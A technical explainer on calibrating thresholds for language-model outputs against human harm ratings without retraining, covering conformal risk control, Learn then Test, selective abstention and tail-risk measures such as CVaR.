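# Calibrating language-model outputs to human disutility ratings without retraining: thresholds and abstention

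## What is being calibrated, and to what?

Threshold calibration is a way to limit harm from a language model's outputs without retraining the model. An operator collects human ratings for a sample of the outputs, uses the ratings to pick a cutoff on an automatic score, and then releases only outputs that score below the cutoff.

Suppose a company runs every chatbot reply through Detoxify, an open-source classifier that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and one reply scores 0.85. Whether the user should see it depends on the setting. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that a sentence with that score could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in a historical study, where the user may need to see a quotation from an old propaganda leaflet. The classifier gives the same text the same score in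 both settings, so the company hires people to rate a modest number of replies from its own traffic and looks at which scores went with the replies they found harmful. It might then choose a cutoff of 0.3 for an office assistant and 0.9 for an archive's research tool, using the same model and classifier for both.

### The pieces and their names

The *disutility rating*, r, is a human score of how bad an output is, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as the scale allows). It is often an average over several people, which hides how much they disagree. For example, the Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification dataset has labels from up to ten annotators for each of about two million online comments. The *machine score*, r_m, is an automatic estimate of r, and higher is again worse. It costs almost nothing to compute, so the operator has it for every output, whereas r exists only for outputs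 that people have rated.

The *threshold*, λ, is the cutoff on the machine score: the system may release an output y only if r_m(y) < λ. A larger λ is more permissive. Setting λ = 0 blocks every output, and setting it above 1 lets every output through. Much of the older literature thresholds a confidence score, where higher is better, so the inequality is reversed. If no available output passes, the system returns no answer, which is called *abstention*. A refusal counts as r = 0, the convention Chen and colleagues adopt.

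The *calibration set* is the sample of prompts with human-rated outputs that the operator uses to choose λ. It must not overlap with the classifier's training data. A classifier tends to be more accurate on its training data than on new text, so a cutoff chosen on that data would probably be too loose.

*Loss* is the harm from one prompt. *Risk* is a summary of the losses over all the prompts the system will receive, most simply their mean. The choice of summary matters. If 98 prompts in 100 cause no harm and the other two get replies rated 0.9, the mean loss is 0.018, but the mean over the worst 2% is 0.9.

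The operator then fixes two numbers. The *target level*, α, is the highest risk allowed. The *failure probability*, δ, makes room for bad luck in sampling, since a calibration set may happen to contain unusually mild outputs, and the threshold chosen from it, λ̂, will then be too permissive. The promise reads

P( risk(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the drawing of the calibration set. With δ = 0.05, if a hundred operators each drew their own set and followed the same recipe, on average no more than five would end up with a threshold that breaks the limit. Those five could not tell from their own samples that they were the unlucky ones.

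The guarantee also requires future prompts to resemble the sample. The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration and future cases together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single population of prompts satisfy this assumption, but it generally fails when ratings of office prompts are applied to the archive.

None of this changes the model's weights, whereas the better-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), does. In RLHF, developers train a *reward model* on human preferences to give higher scores to outputs people like better, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. A reward with its sign flipped can stand in for a disutility score, but as Chen and colleagues note, it captures only the order of preferences, so a reward of 2 has no fixed meaning in units of harm.

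### Two senses of "calibration"

In most of machine learning, calibration instead means *probability calibration*, or matching stated confidence to observed frequency. A weather forecaster is well calibrated in this sense if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance. A toxicity classifier is well calibrated if about 85 per cent of the comments it scores at 0.85 are toxic.

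Threshold calibration has no such requirement. It uses the scores as they are and sets a cutoff. Squaring every machine score would ruin the scores' probability calibration but would not affect the threshold method, because a cutoff of 0.5 would become 0.25 and exactly the same outputs would pass.

The distinction matters in practice because toxicity scores look like probabilities. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines the classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017 and that became the default tool for measuring toxicity. The paper found that the classifier's score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators, and that Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic. If a score were perfectly calibrated on such a dataset, and real traffic differed only in that 2 per cent of comments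 were toxic, Bayes' rule would put the chance that a comment scored 0.85 is toxic at about one in ten. An operator who read the score as a probability would therefore greatly overestimate that chance, but could find the actual rate by having people rate a sample of the real traffic.

Chen and colleagues sketch a way to give the score a usable scale afterwards, by computing the threshold for every possible α and relabelling each output with the smallest α whose threshold reaches its score. They leave the theory of the relabelled score to future work.

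### Why the two scores diverge

Some of the gap comes from how the classifier was trained. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues report that its instructions to annotators require only one of these two conditions, so the training labels cover more than the definition does. Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and inherits the same notion of toxicity. According to its documentation, profanity scores as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Scores can also differ by language. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

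Opinion also changes over time, and so do classifiers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took a standard collection of about 100,000 web-text prompts that Perspective had scored before September 2020 and rescored it with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676 because Jigsaw had retrained the classifier in between. When they rescored the outputs of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. A cutoff therefore applies only to the classifier version it was chosen for. Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so operators who still rely on it will have to choose a new classifier and a new cutoff.

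A shifted or stretched scale would do no damage by itself, because the threshold can shift with it. Disagreement about order is worse. The usual measure is *Spearman's rank correlation*, ρ, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only their ranks. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Take five outputs, each the reply to a different prompt:

| Output | Human rating r | Machine score r_m | Human rank | Machine rank |
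|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.55 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.85 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.40 | 5 | 3 |

Output E might be implicit hate speech with no rude words, a type that Perspective systematically missed, according to Hartmann and colleagues. With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

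Suppose the limit on mean harm is α = 0.1, ignoring sampling error. A threshold of 0.40 releases A and B, for a mean of 0.02 over the five prompts. Raising the threshold further would next release E and bring the mean to 0.2, so the system can release only two answers. If the machine had ranked the outputs as people did, it could also have released C, for a mean of 0.08.

A single correlation can mislead here, though. Suppose the machine order had been B, C, A, D, E. The sum of squared differences is again 6 and ρ is still 0.7, but a cut between A and D now releases the same three outputs that a perfect ranking would. A threshold's usefulness depends on whether harmful outputs receive low scores, whereas ρ averages over the whole list.

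Measured agreement between model scores and human ratings varies. In *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models respond to individual students, safety scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rank correlation of 0.83 with averaged human ratings, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o. Automatic judges also disagree with one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three of them in pairs using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, and found values of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. Chen and colleagues ran experiments with correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78, but without human participants. They used Detoxify's scores in place of human ratings, and scores from copies of Detoxify retrained on skewed data as the machine ratings.

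### From the reject option to risk control

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than language models. C. K. Chow of IBM, who had worked on machines that read printed characters, set out its theory in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule accepts the most probable reading of a character if its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise sends the character to a person or for rescanning. Each accepted reading then has a probability of at most t of being wrong, so the overall error rate cannot exceed t.

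Rejection prevents some errors, but it also sends the person some characters that the machine would have read correctly. Chow showed that t is also the rate at which additional rejections reduce errors. At t = 0.05, avoiding one more error takes about twenty more rejections, including nineteen characters the machine would have read correctly.

Chow's guarantee assumes that the probabilities are correct, but applying the rule only requires knowing which side of the cutoff each probability falls on (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If the cutoff is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the real probability is 0.88 or 0.96. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used labelled data instead of assuming correct probabilities. They took a trained image classifier and any confidence score that ranks its answers,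 and used a labelled sample to search for a cutoff that keeps the error rate below a target with probability at least 1 − δ. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network was wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time when it answered everything. With a target of 1 per cent and δ = 0.001, it answered 78.6 per cent of the test images and was wrong on 0.92 per cent of those.

Most of this method also applies to a chatbot, but the risk may be averaged over different cases. *Selective classification*, as this line of work is known, measures error only among accepted cases. If refusals count as zero harm and the average covers all prompts, the same system looks better. For example, a chatbot that answers half its prompts, with a mean harm of 0.2 on those, has an overall risk of 0.1. Two guarantees are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

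*Conformal prediction* handles uncertainty by returning a set of labels, say "wolf or husky", large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, rather than by declining to answer. *Conjunction Subspaces Test for Conformal and Selective Classification* (2024) observes that such a classifier will typically not reject at all, because it has to meet that probability. A chatbot has no short list of labels, so the useful generalisation for language models was *conformal risk control*, which also tunes one parameter on held-out data but limits a chosen loss. One branch, Learn then Test, runs statistical tests on the candidate settings and corrects for the number of tests. Chen and colleagues took human-rated harm as the loss and extended the limit from averages to the worst outcomes. Their guarantee does not depend on how well the machine score agrees with people, but a poor score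 leads to extra refusals or extra sampling.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, would class such a threshold as a *dependent rejector*, a separate step that uses the model's output and can be added to an existing model. Its quality depends heavily on the score it uses. The alternative is to train refusal into the model, which lets answering and refusing improve together but fixes the refusal rate once training ends. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared the two approaches on factual questions, across three language models and three benchmarks. Its method, which optimises answering separately and leaves refusal to an external threshold, had an error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three trained-in methods at the same answer rate. The comparison measured factual errors rather than harm,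 so it applies to toxicity only by analogy, but it suggests that an external threshold need not be the weaker choice.

### Refusing everything

Setting λ to 0 trivially satisfies any of these guarantees, because the system then never answers, every loss is zero, and the risk is below any positive α. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to bring the risk as close to α as possible from below, since a lower risk means more refusals or more computing time.

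Setting r to zero for a refusal is also a convention. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets no answer may be worse off, but r doesn't include that harm. The problem therefore has to account for usefulness elsewhere. Selective classification does this in the objective. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) defines the task as either answering as many cases as possible while keeping the risk under a target, or minimising the risk while answering at least a set share of cases.

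Two methods can keep within the same risk limit and still differ widely in how often they abstain. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) compared two methods that both kept within a risk limit of 0.2. The one that used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, had to refuse over 80 per cent of the programming tasks, compared with 30 per cent for the other.

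## How does a threshold keep average human-rated harm below a limit?

A threshold of 0 satisfies any limit, so the operator needs to find how far λ can rise before mean harm exceeds α. The mean over all future prompts is unknown, so the operator estimates it from the calibration set and leaves a margin for error. Conformal risk control, risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test are three ways to compute that margin. With the same 199 rated outputs and the same limit, they can allow from zero to nine harmful releases, partly because their guarantees differ.

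### A loss that only goes up

Suppose the model gives one output per prompt. For calibration prompt i, with human rating r_i and machine score r_m,i, the loss at threshold λ is

L_i(λ) = r_i if r_m,i < λ, and 0 otherwise.

As λ rises from 0, this loss stays at zero until λ passes the output's machine score, then jumps to r_i and stays there, because a more permissive threshold still releases everything that a stricter one did. A loss that moves in only one direction is called *monotone*. The sum of these losses is also monotone, so the total harm in the calibration set increases in steps as λ rises.

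This makes the threshold easy to find. The operator sorts the outputs by machine score, adds up their human ratings from the lowest score upwards, and stops just before the running total exceeds some allowance. For the five outputs A to E above, the machine order is A, B, E, C, D and the running totals are 0, 0.1, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.9. With an allowance of 0.5, the operator releases A and B. There is no need to check higher thresholds, because the total can't fall.

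The allowance must be slightly smaller than n times α. The operator picks the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable on one sample, so harm on that sample tends to understate the harm the threshold would allow on new outputs.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control dates from 2022. Most papers on it tune the size of a set of labels, where a larger λ means less loss, so they look for the smallest acceptable λ. For a release threshold the direction reverses, and the rule is to take the largest λ for which

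(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 is the worst loss that the next prompt could cause. Rearranged, the rule limits the total calibration loss to α(n + 1) − 1. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the limit is 200 × 0.05 − 1 = 9. If raters only mark outputs as harmful or not, the threshold is the machine score of the tenth harmful output, counting up from the lowest score, and the system holds back that output and everything scored above it. With graded ratings, a total of 9 could come from nine outputs rated 1 or thirty rated 0.3, and both count the same toward the mean. With α still at 0.05, the limit is negative for fewer than 19 prompts, and the operator has to refuse everything.

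The proof that this works uses a threshold λ*, the largest λ at which the n calibration losses and the future prompt's loss total at most α(n + 1). Choosing λ* would require seeing all n + 1 losses.

The operator's threshold, λ̂, cannot exceed λ*. At λ̂ the calibration losses total at most α(n + 1) − 1 and the future prompt adds at most 1, so λ̂ also meets the condition that defines λ*. Since loss never falls as λ rises, the future prompt's loss is no greater at λ̂ than at λ*.

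The threshold λ* does not depend on the order of the n + 1 prompts. Under exchangeability, the future prompt is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ* equals the expected average of all n + 1 losses at λ*, which is at most α. Its expected loss at λ̂ is therefore also at most α.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) separates the two steps of this argument. The exchangeability step works for any rule that ignores the order of the data. Only the comparison between λ̂ and λ* needs a monotone loss, and this step fails for some other definitions of risk.

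The rule is a little too cautious because it reserves room for a future loss of 1, which seldom happens. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to compute the unused part of the allowance in each possible completed sample and make use of it. The resulting rule keeps the same guarantee and is never stricter than the original. In an image-classification test with 50 calibration points and a 15 per cent limit, it raised the mean loss from 14.21 to 14.95 per cent and cut the average answer from 10.77 candidate labels to 8.92. Larger calibration sets leave less room for improvement, since at n = 199 the reserve takes up only half a percentage point of the limit.

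Conformal risk control needs only the model's outputs and scores. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses it with a few hundred examples to decide when a helpful or cheap language model may answer alone and when a more cautious "guardian" should choose. The paper computes its loss from the guardian's scores, so the limit applies to human-rated harm only if the guardian is a person.

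### An average over many operators

The guarantee just proved is E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expectation is over both the calibration data and the future prompt. The bound therefore holds on average across the thresholds that different calibration samples would produce, and any one of those thresholds may allow average harm above α.

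In the running example, suppose that harm is yes or no, the prompts are independent draws, no two machine scores tie, and well over 5 per cent of the model's outputs are harmful. Each operator puts the threshold at the tenth harmful output. By a standard result on ranked samples, the true risk at that threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 190. Its mean is 10/200, exactly the 5 per cent limit. About nine operators in ten would have a true risk between 2.8 and 7.8 per cent, and 46 per cent of all operators would be over the limit.

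A platform that recalibrates every week, or runs hundreds of separately calibrated thresholds, may not mind, because the overshoots and undershoots roughly cancel. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year gets a single draw from that distribution. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) makes a similar criticism in Bayesian terms, faulting the usual conformal methods for using only the expected loss when the calibration losses also carry information about how far the true risk might lie from it.

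### Risk-controlling prediction sets

The alternative is the promise defined earlier, that at most a share δ of operators end up with an unsafe threshold. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, showed how to keep this promise using an upper confidence bound. For each λ, the operator computes the mean harm in the calibration set and adds a margin. The sum is an upper bound that, at any single λ, is at least the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator then raises λ from 0 and stops before the bound reaches α.

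The operator checks the bound at many thresholds, but because the loss is monotone, the bound only has to hold at one of them. Let λ_α be the threshold at which the true risk equals α. The operator can end up with a true risk above α only by moving past λ_α, which requires the bound there to be below α even though the true risk is α. Because λ_α is fixed before anyone collects the data, this happens with probability at most δ. The argument requires independent draws from one population, a somewhat stronger condition than exchangeability.

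The size of the margin depends on the bound. The simplest comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true mean:

upper bound = calibration mean + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 199 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.087, which exceeds the 0.05 limit. Even if the raters found no harm in the released outputs, the operator could not certify any threshold that releases anything. Certifying one with zero observed harm takes at least ln(1/δ)/(2α²) prompts, or about 600.

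An exact binomial test does far better when harm is rated yes or no. If the true risk were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no harmful release in n prompts would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59.

The tenfold gap arises because the simple Hoeffding bound uses only the range of the losses, 0 to 1, and so allows for a variance as high as 0.25, that of a fair coin flip. A loss with a mean of 0.05 cannot have a variance above 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The gap widens as the limit α tightens, because the number of prompts required is proportional to 1/α² for the simple bound and roughly to 1/α for the binomial test. For a 1 per cent limit, the minimums are about 15,000 and 299 prompts.

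Bates and colleagues include the simple bound only as an illustration. They also give a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality, which at zero observed harm reduces to the same (1 − α)ⁿ as the binomial test. It too needs only 59 prompts, and it accepts graded ratings. For n = 199 and α = δ = 0.05, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Total harm allowed in 199 prompts | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | Mean risk across operators is at most 5% |
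| Exact binomial (yes/no harm only) | 4 | At least 95% of operators have a risk of at most 5% |
| Tighter Hoeffding | about 3.4 | At least 95% of operators have a risk of at most 5% |
| Simple Hoeffding | none | At least 95% of operators have a risk of at most 5% |

The stronger guarantee requires reducing the number of harmful releases allowed from nine to four. The threshold then goes at the fifth harmful output, the true risk averages 2.5 per cent, and only 2.7 per cent of operators exceed the limit, compared with 46 per cent before. The further drop from four to none brings no benefit and results only from using a cruder inequality.

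For graded ratings, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to how much the losses vary. It works like a betting game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly stakes part of it on the next loss being smaller than some value R. If the true mean loss is R or more, the game is never in the gambler's favour, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. The upper bound on the mean loss is the smallest R at which the gambler would have reached 1/δ units on the calibration data.

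In their simulations, this bound was the tightest for graded losses. The normal approximation too often fell below the true mean when harm was rare and the sample was small, so it is a poor choice here.

Fifty-nine prompts is also the minimum, since it assumes that nobody finds any harm. To bring the upper bound within about 10 per cent of the true risk, Bates and colleagues suggest around 1,000 calibration points for a limit of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. A smaller set is still safe, but it leads to more refusals.

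### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, dropped the requirement that loss rise with λ. They treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. Before looking at the ratings, the operator lists candidate thresholds λ_1, …, λ_N.
2. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true risk is above α.
3. The operator computes a *p-value* for each. If the threshold is in fact unsafe, the p-value has at most a 5 per cent chance of being 0.05 or less, and likewise for any other level. With yes/no harm, the p-value is the chance of seeing so few harmful releases if the true risk were exactly α.
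4. The operator keeps the thresholds with small enough p-values, using a correction that holds the chance of keeping even one unsafe threshold to δ.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, requires a p-value of at most δ/N, which is strict when there are many candidates. With 1,001 candidates spaced 0.001 apart and δ = 0.05, a threshold passes only if its p-value is below about 0.00005. In the 199-prompt example, a single harmful release already gives a p-value of 0.0004, so only thresholds with no harmful releases pass.

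*Fixed-sequence testing* largely avoids this problem. The operator fixes an order in advance, normally from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. No correction is necessary because the operator can keep an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. In the example, this again allows four harmful releases.

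When loss is monotone, fixed-sequence testing with binomial p-values gives the same threshold as risk-controlling prediction sets with the matching bound, apart from rounding to the grid. The argument for fixed-sequence testing is also nearly the same, with the first unsafe threshold in the list replacing λ_α, but it doesn't require risk to keep rising after that threshold. The operator can test thresholds in any order chosen without using the calibration ratings, although with a poor order a test will fail early and end the procedure.

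The guarantee holds simultaneously for every threshold kept, so an operator can choose among them based on another quality, such as helpfulness measured on the same prompts, without weakening the guarantee.

### Harm per prompt and harm per answer

The limits so far apply to mean harm over all prompts, whereas selective classification averages over the answered ones only. The share of prompts answered links the two figures:

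harm among answers = harm over all prompts / share answered.

If abstentions count as zero harm, mean harm is 4 per cent over all prompts, and the system answers 40 per cent of them, then mean harm among the answers is 10 per cent. An operator can therefore meet a 5 per cent limit on mean harm over all prompts while mean harm among the answers is twice that limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the share of prompts answered *coverage* or *participation*, and the harm among answers *selective risk*.

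The all-prompts figure can fall without any answer becoming less harmful. Refusing half of all prompts at random halves it but leaves the expected harm per answer unchanged. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* makes the same point about hallucination rates, which random refusal lowers without improving any decision. The all-prompts figure would also fall if many blatantly abusive requests arrived and were all refused, even if the answers to other prompts stayed the same. It is still the natural measure for an operator accountable for total harm per thousand requests, but a claim about how far users can trust what they read should use expected harm per answer.

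Harm among answers is harder to control, because it can fall as λ rises. The five outputs from earlier are enough to show it:

| Released, in machine order | Mean harm over all five prompts | Mean harm among answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A, B, E | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| A, B, E, C | 0.26 | 0.325 |
| A, B, E, C, D | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The fourth answer, C, has a rating of 0.3, below the average of the first three, so adding it lowers the average. With a limit of 0.33, the average is within the limit for the first two answers, above it for the first three, within it again for the first four and above it for the first five, so there is no longer a single point at which the threshold becomes unsafe.

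The limit can be rewritten without the division. Average harm among answers is at most α when the expected value of (loss − α), counted only over answered prompts, is zero or less. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this running sum in the yes/no case, where each correct answer lowers it by α and each wrong one raises it by 1 − α. Because the sum can move in both directions, a stricter threshold may have a larger loss, and the proof of conformal risk control no longer holds.

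If the total loss rises and falls as the threshold changes, searching for the most permissive acceptable threshold can easily select one that passed by chance. An artificial example adapted from *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) has 1,000 settings that each have a true risk of 10 per cent, with independent losses, plus one safe fallback. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, each unsafe setting has only a 0.4 per cent chance of passing the conformal risk control rule. But the chance that at least one of them passes is about 98 per cent, and the search will then choose an unsafe setting.

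Neighbouring thresholds on a real machine score share most of their data, so their sampling errors are far from independent and the danger is usually much smaller. It can still affect published methods. *LEC* (2025) calibrated language models' answers by taking the largest threshold that satisfied the rewritten limit on the sample, with a small buffer. It reported error rates below target on its datasets, but such results do not establish the guarantee. Wang and colleagues constructed an exact case, with independent draws, in which the true error rate among answers exceeds the limit.

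Several repairs keep a guarantee about expected harm. Aldirawi and colleagues lower the target in advance by an amount that grows with the number of candidate thresholds and shrinks with the sample size. For 100 thresholds the reduction is 0.056 with 1,000 prompts and 0.018 with 10,000, so a 5 per cent limit with 1,000 prompts leaves a target below zero. Angelopoulos relates the possible excess to stability, meaning how many places the threshold moves in the score ranking when one prompt is removed from the data. If the largest such move averages two places, then at n = 199 and α = 0.05 the excess over the rewritten limit is at most 1.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues point out that this excess must be divided by the share of prompts answered to give a rate among answers, which makes it nearly 5 points when the system answers 40 per cent. Their method first certifies a safe threshold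 on separate data and then searches only a short distance above it. On three question-answering benchmarks it released more answers than the safe threshold alone, but it was conservative where that threshold had only narrowly passed certification.

Fixed-sequence testing gives the stronger guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ, and needs no such adjustment. The operator tests thresholds in a fixed order, computes each p-value from the answered prompts alone, and stops at the first failure. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) applies this procedure to language models on a grid of 200 thresholds. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes choosing the largest threshold whose upper bound on error among answers meets the target. If each bound holds only for its own threshold, that choice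 can skip thresholds that fail and select a later one that passes by chance. Preventing this requires either stopping at the first failure or using a bound that holds for all thresholds simultaneously. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried such simultaneous bounds and found that they performed quite poorly in practice.

The scan can also stop too soon. With a limit of 0.33, it would stop at output E and never reach C. *Learn then Test* therefore allows several starting points along the list and divides δ evenly among them.

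Another difficulty is that the strictest thresholds release few answers. With α = δ = 0.05, a threshold that releases fewer than 59 answers cannot pass, so a scan that starts at one ends immediately. The operator has to start at a threshold that releases enough answers, and may use the machine scores to choose it but not the human ratings. Kotte skips thresholds with fewer than 20 answers, and Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped those with fewer than 25 in an image-classification test.

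In the running example, a limit on harm among answers is stricter than a limit over all prompts. Suppose the model answers 80 of the 199 prompts at some threshold. One harmful answer among the 80 gives a p-value of 0.086, which is too high, so the threshold passes only if the raters find none. Under a 5 per cent limit over all prompts, the same threshold could pass with four harmful answers.

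## How can a threshold limit the worst outputs rather than the average?

Under a limit on mean harm, nine outputs rated 1 count the same as thirty rated 0.3, although many operators would much rather release the thirty. Chen and colleagues keep the single threshold λ and the human-rated calibration set, but limit the worst losses instead of the mean. This requires a way to measure the tail and a way to bound that measure from a sample, and finding the bound is much harder than choosing the measure.

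### Measuring the tail

Suppose ten prompts have outputs with these human ratings:

0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8

The mean is 0.215. The *value at risk*, VaR_β, is the β-quantile of the loss, the smallest number such that at least a share β of the losses are at or below it. For β = 0.8 it is the eighth rating, 0.3. VaR does not depend on how bad the remaining losses are. If the last two ratings were both 1, VaR_0.8 would still be 0.3.

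The *conditional value at risk*, CVaR_β, is the average loss over the worst 1 − β share of prompts. Here the worst 20 per cent are the outputs rated 0.6 and 0.8, so CVaR_0.8 is 0.7, and it would rise to 1 if both were rated 1. A common shortcut, averaging every loss at or above the VaR, goes wrong when ratings come in lumps. It would take in the 0.3 as well and give 0.57, because it averages three outputs in ten instead of two. A formula that holds for any distribution, with or without ties, is

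CVaR_β = the minimum over t of  t + E[max(r − t, 0)] / (1 − β).

At t = 0.3, two of the ten outputs exceed t, by 0.3 and 0.5, so the average excess over all ten is 0.08. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.4, and adding t gives 0.7. No other t gives a lower result.

Both measures are *distortion risk measures*, which are weighted averages of the quantiles of the loss, with weights that the operator chooses and that sum to 1. Equal weights on all quantiles give the mean, equal weights on those above β give CVaR_β, and all the weight on one quantile gives VaR. The measures can also be mixed, and *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes a mixture with 95 per cent of the weight on the mean and 5 per cent on CVaR_0.9, which comes to 0.24 for the ten ratings. If the weights never decrease as the losses get worse, the measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

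An operator can check a limit on VaR with the exact binomial test. VaR_0.95 ≤ α means that at most 5 per cent of prompts have a loss above α, so the operator counts how many calibration prompts do. With 199 prompts and δ = 0.05, at most four can exceed α.

CVaR is harder because it depends on the size of the worst losses, which are rare in a sample. If harm is rated yes or no and at most a fraction 1 − β of prompts lead to harm, CVaR_β is mean harm divided by 1 − β. Keeping CVaR_0.9 below 0.25 then means keeping mean harm below 0.025. Even if the raters find no harm, the operator needs at least 119 prompts to show this with δ = 0.05, compared with 59 for a 5 per cent limit on the mean.

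### From candidates to a threshold

The method of Chen and colleagues works with several responses per prompt:

1. For each calibration prompt x, the operator samples a number of responses from the model and filters them for quality and variety. The survivors form the candidate set C(x), and people rate every one of them.
2. For each threshold λ on a grid, the operator keeps the candidates with machine scores below λ. Call this smaller set C_λ(x).
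3. The loss for the prompt, r_λ(x), is the worst human rating in C_λ(x), or 0 if the set is empty.
4. From the n losses at each λ, the operator estimates the chosen tail risk and adds a confidence margin to get an upper bound.
5. Starting from the strictest threshold, the operator moves up the grid and stops at the last λ before the bound first exceeds α. This is λ̂.

A new prompt has no human ratings. The operator generates candidates in the same way, discards those that score λ̂ or more, and releases any one of the rest. If none remain, the system abstains.

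Taking the worst rating in step 3 keeps the loss monotone. Suppose a prompt has three candidates with machine scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and human ratings of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1. The operator always releases the most informative candidate available, which in this example is the one with the highest machine score. As λ rises, the rating of the released output rises from 0.05 to 0.3, then falls to 0.1. The worst rating in the kept set also rises from 0.05 to 0.3 but stays there, because adding a candidate can never lower a maximum.

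Any candidate the operator picks from C_λ(x) has a rating of at most r_λ(x). This holds for every prompt, so every quantile of the released losses is at most the matching quantile of the worst-case losses, and the same is true of any weighted average of quantiles. The operator can therefore pick the candidate with the lowest machine score, the longest one or one at random, and can change the rule after calibration without changing λ̂.

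A threshold that limits the worst output has to be more cautious than one that limits the average. If each of 20 kept candidates independently had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, a random pick would be harmful for 1 per cent of prompts, but the worst of the 20 would be harmful for 18 per cent, and λ̂ has to be set according to the second figure. Candidates for the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the real gap is probably smaller. The raters' workload also grows, since 1,000 prompts with 20 candidates each need 20,000 ratings.

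### The L-statistic bound

An *L-statistic* is a weighted sum of sorted data, such as the sample median or a trimmed mean. Chen and colleagues use one to estimate any distortion risk. They sort the n losses and give each the weight that the risk measure assigns to its range of quantiles. For CVaR_0.8 and ten losses, the eight smallest get a weight of 0 and the two largest get 0.5 each, which gives the 0.7 found above.

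With many prompts, an estimate of this kind varies from sample to sample in a roughly normal way. The upper bound is therefore

R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + z · σ̂(λ)/√n,

where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.645 for δ = 0.05. For CVaR the standard deviation has a simple form:

σ̂² = (sample variance of max(r_i, v)) / (1 − β)²,

where v is the sample VaR. The formula raises every loss below v to v before measuring the spread, because differences among the milder losses have no effect on the tail average. Dividing by (1 − β)² makes the margin grow as the tail gets thinner.

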